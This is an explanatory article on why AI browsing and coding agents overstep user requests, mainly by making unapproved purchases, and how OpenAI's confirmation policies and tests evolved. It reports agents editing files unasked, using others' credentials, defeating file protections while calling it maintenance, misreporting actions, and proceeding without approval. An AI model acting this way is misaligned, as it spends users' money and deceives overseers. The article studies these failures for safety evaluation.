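People often ask for things indirectly. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but is usually a request. Linguists use the term "illocutionary force" for what a speaker does by saying a sentence, and *DRInQ* (2026) applies the concept to questions. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) ranks requests by directness, from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy". The less direct the request, the more the listener has to infer. As *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) points out, "can you" may introduce either an enquiry or a request, so the listener must judge whether the speaker wants information or action.

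"Find" is ambiguous in a different way. "Find me a table for two" is already a command, but it doesn't specify where the job ends. A free table is little use without a reservation, so many people would expect the listener to book it. But a list of egg prices is useful by itself, so someone who asks for one may not want the eggs bought. Zhang and colleagues include this problem among their pressures as "vague authorization scope".

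"Compare" is less ambiguous than "find", because hardly anyone says "compare prices" to mean "buy". If the user had first mentioned that the smoke alarm was beeping, an agent might take the battery request as a hint that they wanted batteries soon. Without such context, the wording is a poor explanation for why an agent would place an order.

The best evidence that agents mistake questions for instructions comes from programming. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent and cut each one off partway. An AI model then took over the user's role and asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked about a better way to handle software builds, Kimi K3 reasoned, "This is a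 question, but it might be inviting a solution," and then edited the file.

These rates may overstate the problem. An AI judge counted any change to a file, and a human reviewer agreed with it in only seven of ten sampled cases. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the reviewer didn't consider important. The people in these sessions had also let the agent write all their code, so a question about the code could plausibly have been an invitation to fix it. A shopper who has only asked for prices gives an agent less reason to infer that they want it to buy something.

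Earlier language models often made the opposite mistake of missing implied requests. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that most models understood indirect speech less well than direct speech, and that both models and people did worst on indirect requests. A model that missed such a request would take "find" too literally and not buy when the user wanted it to.

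When Fowler asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, it made no transaction, which is also evidence against a simple explanation based on wording. If wording were the main cause of unapproved purchases, agents should order the batteries more often after "find me" than after "compare", and hardly ever after "compare, but don't buy". Similar rates for all three would suggest that wording isn't the main cause.

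### Training that rewards the purchase

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a program scores the results. Training then makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends on completing a purchase, the model may learn to complete one whenever a task looks like shopping.

WebShop, a simulated shop for training and testing agents, scores them this way. Yao, Chen and colleagues (*WebShop*, 2022) filled it with 1.18 million products from Amazon. They collected 12,087 written requests by showing paid workers a product and asking them to write a command telling a shopping agent to find it. One request began "Can you find me" and described black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather, with soft soles, for under $90.

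The agent could search, open product pages, choose options and click "Buy". It had no way to report a product back to the user. Clicking "Buy" ended the attempt, and only then did the agent receive a score between 0 and 1:

*score = type match × (features matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (features requested + options requested + 1)*

The type match lowers the score if the agent buys the wrong type of product. The sneaker request includes two features (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the divisor is 4. An agent that bought hard-soled sneakers that met the other three requirements would score 0.75. An agent that found a pair that met every requirement but didn't buy it would score 0. Even a crude program that searched for the exact text of each request and bought the first result averaged about 0.46.

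In WebShop, "find" therefore always means "buy", and buying a partly suitable product is better than buying nothing. An agent that learned this habit might treat the battery request as a request to buy. It would compare the two shops and order from the cheaper one.

Researchers still train agents on WebShop, as in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026). Their scoring varies. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), for example, gives an agent 10 points for success, none for failure, and a small penalty for invalid actions. However, there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Operator on WebShop.

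Companies disclose little about how they train commercial agents. *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times) describes start-ups that build replicas of popular websites, including an Amazon replica called Omnizon, so that agents can learn by trial and error. Developers expect skills learned on the replicas to carry over to the real sites, and a habit of completing purchases could carry over too.

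Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes a program that checks, at the end of each attempt, whether the agent achieved the goal, such as paying a bill. The lab considers "Buy a shirt" a poor training task because it is vague, and prefers "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M." Both versions say "buy", so neither would teach an agent to confuse "find" with "buy". But an agent that trains mostly on complete instructions gets little practice in noticing when an instruction leaves something out.

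Other shopping benchmarks separate searching from buying. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) has 26 tasks about finding the cheapest offer and 15 separate tasks that involve a cart or checkout. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the agent can ask the shopper questions and finishes by recommending one product. Training on tasks like these might teach an agent to stop after giving an answer, but the mix of tasks used to train commercial agents is unknown.

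Some developers have noticed that their own models are overeager. Lim and Neo report that Moonshot suspects training on long tasks made its Kimi K3 model too proactive. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tests, though still rarely. Neither observation shows that rewarding models for finishing tasks is the cause.

To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks that end with a purchase and another on tasks that end with a report. If both copies bought the batteries equally often, the habit would have to come from somewhere else. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

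### Fees that appear only at checkout

To compare the two battery shops fairly, the agent has to open the second shop's checkout page, because the delivery fee appears only there, near the button that places the order. If both shops worked this way, the agent would come within one click of ordering from each.

An agent comparing prices may have to open the checkout page to see hidden fees. That page looks the same whether the user wants to compare or buy. Only the user's request and the record of the agent's earlier steps show that this is a comparison. An agent that does whatever usually comes next on a checkout page would place the order, so hidden fees would be especially risky for an agent that had learned to finish purchases.

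Fowler's order fits this explanation, since Operator was looking for the cheapest eggs including delivery. But hidden fees alone can't explain a purchase, because people who compare prices reach the same page and leave without buying.

Direct evidence is lacking on whether a page's design can lead an agent to buy when it was asked only to compare. One of the pressures in Zhang and colleagues' tasks is an item outside the task but next to something the agent needs. An order button beside the total would fit that description, though this is an extrapolation from their definition. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tests agents on misleading shop pages, but it can't show whether design has this effect because most of its 45 tasks explicitly ask the agent to buy.

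A simple experiment would ask agents only to compare prices in two versions of the same shop, one that shows the full delivered price on the product page and one that adds fees later. If agents placed as many orders in the first version as in the second, the late appearance of fees would not explain the purchases.

### Access mistaken for authority

An agent may treat a saved card as a sign that the user wants it to pay. The battery shopper might have logged in to both shops last month only to track parcels, and never told the agent not to use the cards saved there.

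Lim and Neo tested a similar situation with the same coding models. The user asked the agent to publish some code, but the agent's own login failed, and a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. Each model used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. The true rate may be higher, because in some sessions the agent never found the login. Still, these low rates are only weak evidence that agents treat having access as having permission.

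Another of their tests counts against the simplest form of this explanation. The agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. If agents treated access as authority, they should also have treated the read-only setting as a lack of authority. Instead, they tried to get around it in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model.

Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. The agents may have focused mainly on what the task required and considered whether they had permission only when someone stated a rule. An agent like this might buy the batteries without considering consent at all, so it wouldn't need to interpret the saved card as consent.

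*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such rules on a larger scale, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four coding products and six models. Each request had two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. In a comparison on Claude Code, removing that statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%. The battery shopper also didn't say whether the agent could buy, perhaps because the answer seemed too obvious to mention.

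An experiment could test whether an agent treats a saved card as consent to buy. The agent would need a working card in every version, because without one it couldn't buy anything, whatever it thought the user wanted. The card could have been in the account for years in one version and added by the user just before the request in the other. If the agent treats a card as consent, it should order more often in the second version. Equal rates would be evidence that it doesn't.

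### Permission stretched to the next step

Permission for one step of a purchase can seem to cover the next. The battery shopper might let the agent add the pack to a cart to see the delivery fee. The fee appears only on the checkout page, so the permission reasonably covers opening that page too. Placing the order takes only one more click, but it spends the user's money. Operator may have treated Fowler's permission to add eggs to a cart as permission to buy them.

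Lim and Neo describe GPT-5.6 Terra escalating in this way when it tried to edit a locked file. It first tried to change the file's permissions. When that failed, it identified a second protection as the cause and removed it. It described each step as routine maintenance and never told the user that it had unlocked the file.

In another session, DeepSeek V4 Pro had used a colleague's account to submit code. The simulated user objected, asked it not to use that account, and asked whether it could close the submission or should leave that to the user. The agent took this as permission and used the colleague's account again to close the submission.

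Users also report agents doing more than they were asked. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, classifies 7.5% of reports as actions outside the intended scope of the task and 0.8% as agents going beyond their intended role. In one report from the second category, a user wanted recommendations, but the agent changed the work instead, which is similar to buying the batteries when asked to compare prices. Because these percentages are shares of reported problems, they can't show how often agents overstep.

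An agent may also treat an old instruction as permission if it still seems to apply, which is another of the pressures Zhang and colleagues describe. The battery shopper might have told the agent last winter to reorder batteries for a device whenever they ran low, and the device has since broken.

If agents ordered the batteries just as often when the user had never mentioned a cart, or had told them not to use one, it would be unlikely that they were treating permission to use a cart as permission to buy.

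### Mistakes in long tasks

An agent can also understand the request and still buy something by mistake. The battery shopper might begin with "I'm only comparing, because I have a gift card to use later". By the time the agent reaches the second checkout, it may have seen dozens of pages, and it may give this remark too little weight because it is a tiny part of the text and images the agent is working from. Or the agent may remember the limit but misread the page and, for example, press a button marked "Continue" that submits the order.

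Operator may have misread a page when it bought the eggs, and OpenClaw may have lost track of Summer Yue's limit when it deleted her emails, but neither case shows what caused the unwanted action.

One of the pressures Zhang and colleagues tested is a large amount of material that causes an agent to lose an important early detail. However, they limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, and they acknowledge that they didn't test long tasks. In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The model searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. A longer search gives an agent more chances to overstep. But although Gemini often kept exploring until it reached the limit at high reasoning effort, its overall rate of overstepping was 19.6%, against 19.7% at low effort.

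More reasoning didn't reliably help the other models either. The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. If agents overstepped mainly because they were careless, more reasoning should have helped more consistently.

If agents made unapproved purchases as often in five-step tasks as in fifty-step tasks, forgotten limits would be a poor explanation for them. Telling the agent not to buy would help to identify misread pages, because the instruction should prevent orders that come from misunderstanding the request but can't stop an agent that misidentifies the order button.

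### Why agents don't ask what the user meant

An agent that noticed the ambiguity in "find" could ask the user what they meant. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts their responses to incomplete requests into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of noticing that anything is missing. Stating an assumption works well enough in a written report, because the user can correct it afterwards, but it works badly for a purchase.

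Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, measured how often models notice missing details when they shop. He used WebShop requests and removed details such as color and material from half of them. He then told five models to rate how incomplete each request was, and to ask for clarification if the rating reached a threshold. The models differed widely in how often they asked when details were missing:

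| Model | Incomplete requests in which it asked |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% |

GPT-5.1 also often asked for clarification when it didn't need to, as only 27% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. These models are no longer the latest, and each attempted only about 100 tasks. They would probably be worse at asking in ordinary use, because the test instructions told them to look for missing information. Every WebShop task ends with a purchase, so the test measured whether the models noticed that they didn't know which product to buy. It didn't cover the more important question here, which is whether they would notice that the user might not want to buy anything.

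Training that rewards agents for finishing tasks may be part of the reason. According to *SpeakRL* (2025), it is uncertain whether rewarding only the outcome can teach an agent to ask good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a separate reward for useful questions, but the model learns nothing from this reward in attempts where it never asks one. A model that rarely asks at the start of training may therefore have few chances to learn that asking helps.

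Even when agents ask questions, they may not ask what the user meant. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one model without special training rarely asked which item the user meant. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else. Offering to add an item to the cart is better than ordering it without asking, but it still pushes a user who wanted a price comparison towards a purchase.

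In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, adding a clarification stage raised the success rate but also led to more unnecessary questions. Users seem to complain more about agents that ask too little. *Babysitting AI Agents* counts 276 reports of agents that took consequential actions without asking and 81 of agents that asked when they didn't need to.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after they adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because an agent may be more likely to ask when it is already being careful. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after overstepping.

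An agent's behavior also depends on the program around the model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the coding product. All the models took such actions least often in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Two shopping agents that use the same model could therefore respond differently to the battery request.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

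If the batteries arrived anyway, the user might ask the agent why it bought them. The agent would come up with its explanation after the purchase, and could be wrong, as Smith's agent was about his eggs.

An agent can be wrong about what it did. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) ran eight shopping agents through 160 simulated conversations each and compared the agents' statements with the logs. They call it a "phantom action" when an agent claims to have done something that isn't in the log. A user who wants to know whether the agent asked for confirmation should check the log before trusting the agent's account.

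Reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, because the agent couldn't have adapted it to the user's complaint. But it may not reveal the real cause either. *Just Do It!?* (2025), which tested nine models on 90 computer tasks, found that agents' actions sometimes didn't match their reasoning, and that agents tended to justify actions by pointing to the user's request. An agent that wrote "the user wants batteries" before ordering might have misunderstood "compare", or it might have been about to complete the purchase out of habit and written a reason to fit.

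Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Before Lim and Neo added their written rule, Kimi K3 may have been treating the read-only file as a fault to repair. After they added it, that explanation could not account for all of the model's behavior. In one session, it acknowledged the rule, called it a hard constraint, and looked for a way around it.

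## How did OpenAI change its rule on asking before a purchase?

Since it released Operator, OpenAI has told its browser agents to ask before completing a purchase, so the egg order broke an existing rule. The rule has hardly changed, but OpenAI has changed where it puts the rule, how it tests whether the model obeys it, and, most recently, whether anything besides the model can stop a purchase.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own system cards. Newer models nearly always ask before making a payment in OpenAI's standard tests, but some of them still made unauthorized transactions in tests OpenAI designed to elicit such behavior.

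### The rule in January 2025

To write the rule, OpenAI listed the tasks that users might give Operator and the actions each task would involve. It then rated them by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be undone. Operator was to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as trading stocks. It had to ask before taking other actions with real consequences, including buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

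The instructions that Willison published required the model to ask the user for confirmation at the last step of any task with "external side effects", which included making an appointment or moving a file. This check worked only if the model recognized which click was the last step. The instructions also banned some purchases, including alcohol and cigarettes.

OpenAI first measured how often the model went wrong without these safeguards. On 100 requests like those it expected from users, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. In those five, the model ordered the wrong food, sent an email to the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

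OpenAI then tested whether the finished model would ask before acting, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked first in 92% of the cases where it should have, a measure called confirmation recall. That figure is an average, and OpenAI didn't publish a score for each category, so Operator may have been better or worse than that at asking before purchases.

Confirmation recall counts only the times an agent fails to ask when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though it would be tedious to use. It also doesn't measure whether the question is accurate. An agent that asked Fowler to approve his egg order at the wrong total of $19.68 would presumably have passed.

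### What 92% means over 1,000 actions

Suppose agents with 92% recall take 1,000 actions that they should ask the user about first. They ask before 920 and take the other 80 without asking. Most of those 80 would do no harm, because the user would have said yes.

At OpenAI's error rate of 13%, and assuming mistakes are no more common when the agent fails to ask, the agent would make roughly 10 mistakes that the user had no chance to stop (1,000 × 0.08 × 0.13). About four of these would be hard to reverse or possibly severe, based on OpenAI's rate of 5% of all actions.

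That estimate is probably too low for purchases like Fowler's. An agent that doesn't realize a button places an order will make a mistake and, for the same reason, fail to ask first, so the two failures can happen together.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduce risk by approximately 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure is so close to 92% that OpenAI probably assumed users notice nearly every mistake when the agent asks. If users noticed only three-quarters of those mistakes, the reduction would be 0.92 × 0.75, or 69%.

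The chance of a missed confirmation also grows with the number of purchases a customer makes. If an agent asks before 92% of purchases and each purchase is independent, the chance that it fails to ask at least once in ten purchases is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. If it asks before 98% of purchases, the chance is still 18%.

### Three new products in 2025

In May 2025, three months after telling Fowler that it was working on stricter confirmations, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3, one of its reasoning models. It trained the new model on extra examples of when to ask and when to refuse. When OpenAI (2025) repeated the January test, the new model scored 94%, against 92% for the old one.

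It also asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI wrote that Operator "now" did this, which suggests that the older model had missed some. The improvement is consistent with what the company told Fowler, though OpenAI doesn't connect the new training with the egg purchase.

The overall gain of two percentage points amounts to about 12 extra questions across 607 tasks, a difference that chance alone could produce. OpenAI kept the older version for developers who built their own agents on its model.

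The model itself still had to enforce the rule. OpenAI had a separate monitor that examined each screenshot and paused the agent if a page seemed to contain malicious instructions. But OpenAI listed only confirmations, refusals and watch mode as safeguards against the model's own mistakes.

OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) in July, when ChatGPT agent replaced Operator. The rule and its enforcement stayed the same. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of all the cases where it should have, and in 100.0% of financial transactions.

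It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI's agents had become worse at asking, because the o3 version of Operator had scored 94% in May. But OpenAI also gave lower scores to the two earlier models in the July card:

| Model | Recall when released | Recall in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, original version | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

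OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have changed the tasks or how it graded them. Only scores from the same card are safe to compare. In those scores, ChatGPT agent was about one point below the o3 version and level with the original.

All three scores may also be too low. OpenAI says its figure for ChatGPT agent is an underestimate because a large fraction of the apparent failures were errors in the test. If half of the apparent failures were test errors, the true recall would be about 95.5%.

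ChatGPT agent was worse than the o3 version of Operator at refusing tasks it should not have attempted. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, while Operator refused 98%.

ChatGPT agent kept watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks away. Once it came on, it stayed on for the rest of the task. Watch mode is triggered by the kind of site rather than by the action, as a confirmation is, so a user who walked away from a grocery order probably still had only the confirmation as protection.

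OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT, in a radical shift* (2025) reported, but that feature did not involve a browser agent. A month later, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. ChatGPT's agent could then work in the user's own browser, and people could import their saved passwords into it. One of the suggested tasks in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) was to take a recipe, find a grocery store and order the ingredients.

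The announcement included no new confirmation score. It referred readers to the July card for the safety work, so the same rule presumably applied. The agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as financial institutions' sites, to make sure the user was watching.

Atlas also let users run the agent while logged out, so it couldn't spend from a card saved in an account, even if it misread a request or didn't ask for confirmation. But it also couldn't check past orders or see member prices. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas.

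### What a perfect score leaves open

OpenAI reported a score of 100% for financial transactions in both May and July 2025 but did not disclose how many transactions it had tested, so it is hard to know how reliable those scores are.

If an agent fails to ask with probability *p*, the chance that it asks every time in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure rate remains plausible after a perfect score if it would produce that score at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

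| Transactions tested, all with a question | Failure rate could be as high as | Missed questions per 1,000 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |

The January test averaged about 30 tasks per category. If financial transactions were one category of average size, and the o3 version tried each task once, its perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%. At that rate, its recall on financial transactions would be no better than its overall recall.

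The July test was probably larger. ChatGPT agent scored 99.9% on a companion test of high-stakes messages. If that score is a simple share of trials, the agent failed at least once, and the test needed at least 667 trials for the score to round to 99.9%. If the test of financial transactions had 667 trials too, a perfect score would limit the failure rate to about 0.45%, meaning the agent would fail to ask before at most four or five of every 1,000 purchases.

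Even that limit applies only to purchases like those in the test. OpenAI did not publish the tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether any started with a request like "find the cheapest eggs". An agent could ask for confirmation every time a user tells it to buy something and still place an order without asking when the user only wanted a price.

### A written policy from March 2026

OpenAI trained its first agents, including Operator, to follow a single fixed rule about when to ask the user for confirmation, although Operator also had written instructions. It trained GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in its instructions.

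OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes two layers of policy. OpenAI writes one for high-risk actions across its platform, and developers who build their own agents can add another. If the two conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's, because OpenAI trains its models to rank its instructions above a developer's.

The main benefit is speed, since OpenAI can now change the rule by rewriting a few lines of text. To make Operator's trained-in rule stricter after the egg order, it would have had to retrain the model. A developer can also adapt the policy to a product, for example by making a shopping agent ask before it adds anything to a cart. OpenAI said the same method could let users set stricter rules for themselves, but did not offer this at launch.

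But developers can weaken a policy they can edit. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether the high-risk actions its own layer covers include purchases. The model still enforces both layers, so it can buy without asking if it overlooks its instructions.

OpenAI introduced a new version of its confirmation test at the same time, so the scores from 2026 aren't comparable with those from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, added newer models:

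| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-5.4 got the same scores as GPT-5.2 Thinking, which predates the change. The written policy made the rule easier to adjust, but these scores don't show that it made the model more likely to ask.

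GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model in July, did slightly worse on financial transactions than several of its predecessors. Its recall was 98%, and at that rate it would fail to ask before 20 of every 1,000 purchases. The drop may be due to chance, since a single miss in a test of 50 transactions would produce the same score. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna kept a score of 100%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at asking.

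OpenAI also tries to keep its models from asking for confirmation unnecessarily. In the March card, it tracks unnecessary requests alongside deceptive behavior, using conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A developer could easily raise confirmation recall by making a model ask more often about everything, so recall is more informative when reported with a measure of unnecessary requests. OpenAI hasn't published both measures for the same set of shopping tasks.

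### Three levels of confirmation

OpenAI's guide for developers gives an idea of what a written policy can contain. It sorts risky actions into three levels:

| Level | What the agent does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | Stops and lets the user carry out the step | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always ask | Asks immediately before acting | Payments; deleting data; sending messages; installing software |
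| Pre-approval is enough | Goes ahead if the user's first request explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site; uploading files; passing an age check |

Payments belong to the middle level. The agent should therefore still ask before paying, even if the user writes "buy the cheapest eggs and don't check with me." This is stricter than Link, which lets users approve a budget in advance.

Under the guide, the agent can log in to a shop without asking again if the user requested the login at the start, but it must ask the user to confirm each payment separately.

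The agent also needs specific consent before it types a card number, because the guide counts typing financial information into a form as sharing it. The agent can ask for this consent and confirm the order in the same question, since the guide allows one confirmation for several actions if they are imminent and well defined. If the shop has already saved the card, the agent has no card number to type, so one of its two reasons to stop no longer applies.

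The guide also allows pre-approval for clicking through another site's "are you sure?" warnings, which a shop might display before an unusually large order. If the warning's button completes the purchase, the payment rule should still apply, but the agent has to recognize that clicking it will place the order.

The guide advises developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can, then pause to ask the user just before an action that creates a risk. It calls this the safest default. By the time a shopping agent reaches checkout, it knows the product, the shop and the full price, and can include them in its question. If it asked "May I order eggs?" at the beginning, the user would have to answer without knowing whether they would cost $6 or $31. Asking late also avoids questions about searches that never lead to an order.

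The disadvantage is that an agent that fails to ask is one click from spending money. Asking late also doesn't correct earlier misunderstandings. If Operator had followed this advice, Fowler would have kept his $31.43 but still come back to a full cart instead of the price he wanted.

Permission has to come directly from the user. The guide warns developers that text on a web page, in an email or in a PDF never counts as permission by itself, even if the user pasted it into the conversation. So a banner on a shop's website instructing assistants to complete the order does not count as the user's permission to buy.

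Developers can also restrict the agent's actions themselves, because their own software carries out each click. The guide recommends blocking all sites and actions except those on a permitted list. For instance, a price-comparison agent could run in a browser with no logged-in accounts. It would miss fees that appear only after login, but it couldn't charge a saved card.

### The rule now in force in ChatGPT

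OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to the cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and is part of the paid feature ChatGPT Work.

When ChatGPT's cloud browser launched in July 2026, it worked only on public pages and did not sign in to websites, use autofill or complete payments, according to the original version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. If a site required one of these steps, the task stopped. No earlier OpenAI browser agent had such a strict limit on purchases.

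The restriction on logins lasted only until August. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had said the opposite shortly before. Users now type their password into a secure form that the model can't see, and a separate model checks the request for phishing. The login stays active for later tasks until it expires, so the cloud browser can again have access to a saved card after the user has forgotten about it.

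According to the current version of the help page, ChatGPT asks in the chat before any action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a payment or booking. The rule would cover a restaurant reservation with a $200 no-show fee, even though the user pays nothing when the agent makes it.

A separate setting controls which websites ChatGPT may visit. By default, ChatGPT asks about each new site, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also describes. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Whichever they choose, ChatGPT should still ask before it pays.

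OpenAI's page on the cloud browser doesn't mention watch mode. Users can close their computer while ChatGPT keeps working, and ChatGPT pauses only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. A cloud browser task may run from start to finish with nobody watching, so it matters more that the agent reliably asks for confirmation.

In the July version of the page, OpenAI advised users to check the website, the item, the date and the price before they confirmed. But it doesn't promise that ChatGPT's question will include all of these details. ChatGPT could ask only "Shall I place the order?" and still comply with the rule as written. A user who didn't open the browser could then approve a membership they never saw.

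### Testing the policy on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI published a test of what its models did rather than whether they asked first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. To make mistakes easy, OpenAI included ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but a careful agent could still complete every task safely.

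OpenAI ran the models both with and without the written confirmation policy, which users get by default. The rates of unauthorized transactions were:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI tested each model with and without the written policy, and this comparison is the best evidence that the policy prevents unwanted transactions. The policy cut the rate of unwanted transactions by about four-fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only about a third for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had less room to improve because its rate without the policy was already slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with it. It had apparently learned much of the necessary caution in training.

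These percentages don't apply to ordinary shopping, where few requests contain this many traps, but they show that a high score on the confirmation test doesn't rule out unauthorized transactions. GPT-5.6 Luna asked before every financial transaction on that test in July, yet it made unauthorized transactions in 5.3% of these harder tasks with the policy in place. Both results can be right, because a model may reliably ask when it recognizes that it needs permission but mistake ambiguous instructions for permission.

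The card's safety and alignment tests don't include a new confirmation-recall score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also didn't repeat the transaction test in its sections on the two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

An outside test in the same card found a failure that confirmation recall would miss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. The model often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. Hacking challenges are very different from grocery orders, but a shopping agent could also ask for permission and then go ahead before the user answers.

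### Always-on agents and a second model

At the end of September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents based on GPT-6 Astra that run continuously and take on work without a new request each time. Each has its own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI wrote a special confirmation policy for them and gave it higher priority among their instructions than it has in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Testers tried to trick dots in shopping, email and other everyday work. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, so OpenAI tightened the policy. The retests included users who had told their dot never to ask for permission. OpenAI reports that the new policy mitigated the problems even in those cases, so such an instruction apparently doesn't count as approval for everything.

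An agent that runs for weeks also has to notice when its permissions change. In 17 simulated tasks, OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions while it was working, and the dot adapted correctly every time. Seventeen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in six. OpenAI gave no sample size for the perfect scores on purchases.

Dots had more trouble when the limits changed from task to task without the user saying so. OpenAI gave them an initial task, several related ones and then a final one. It flagged 8.6% of samples for going moderately beyond what the user had authorized when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the breaches were severe, and the examples involve shared documents and information rather than purchases. But a dot that was allowed to buy office supplies in one task could later buy something when the user only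 asked it to compare prices.

OpenAI also adapted a safeguard called auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain actions before they happen and can block them. The risks OpenAI tested included an agent spending money or entering an agreement without sufficient approval. It created 30 difficult examples of each risk and measured how many the reviewer caught. Because a reviewer could catch every bad purchase by blocking everything, OpenAI also replayed 5,000 real requests from its employees' dots to measure how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work.

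The reviewer generally performed well, but did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action. Requests like "find the cheapest eggs" can leave that unclear. A second model may therefore be better at catching an agent that forgets to ask than at catching one that misunderstands what the user wanted.

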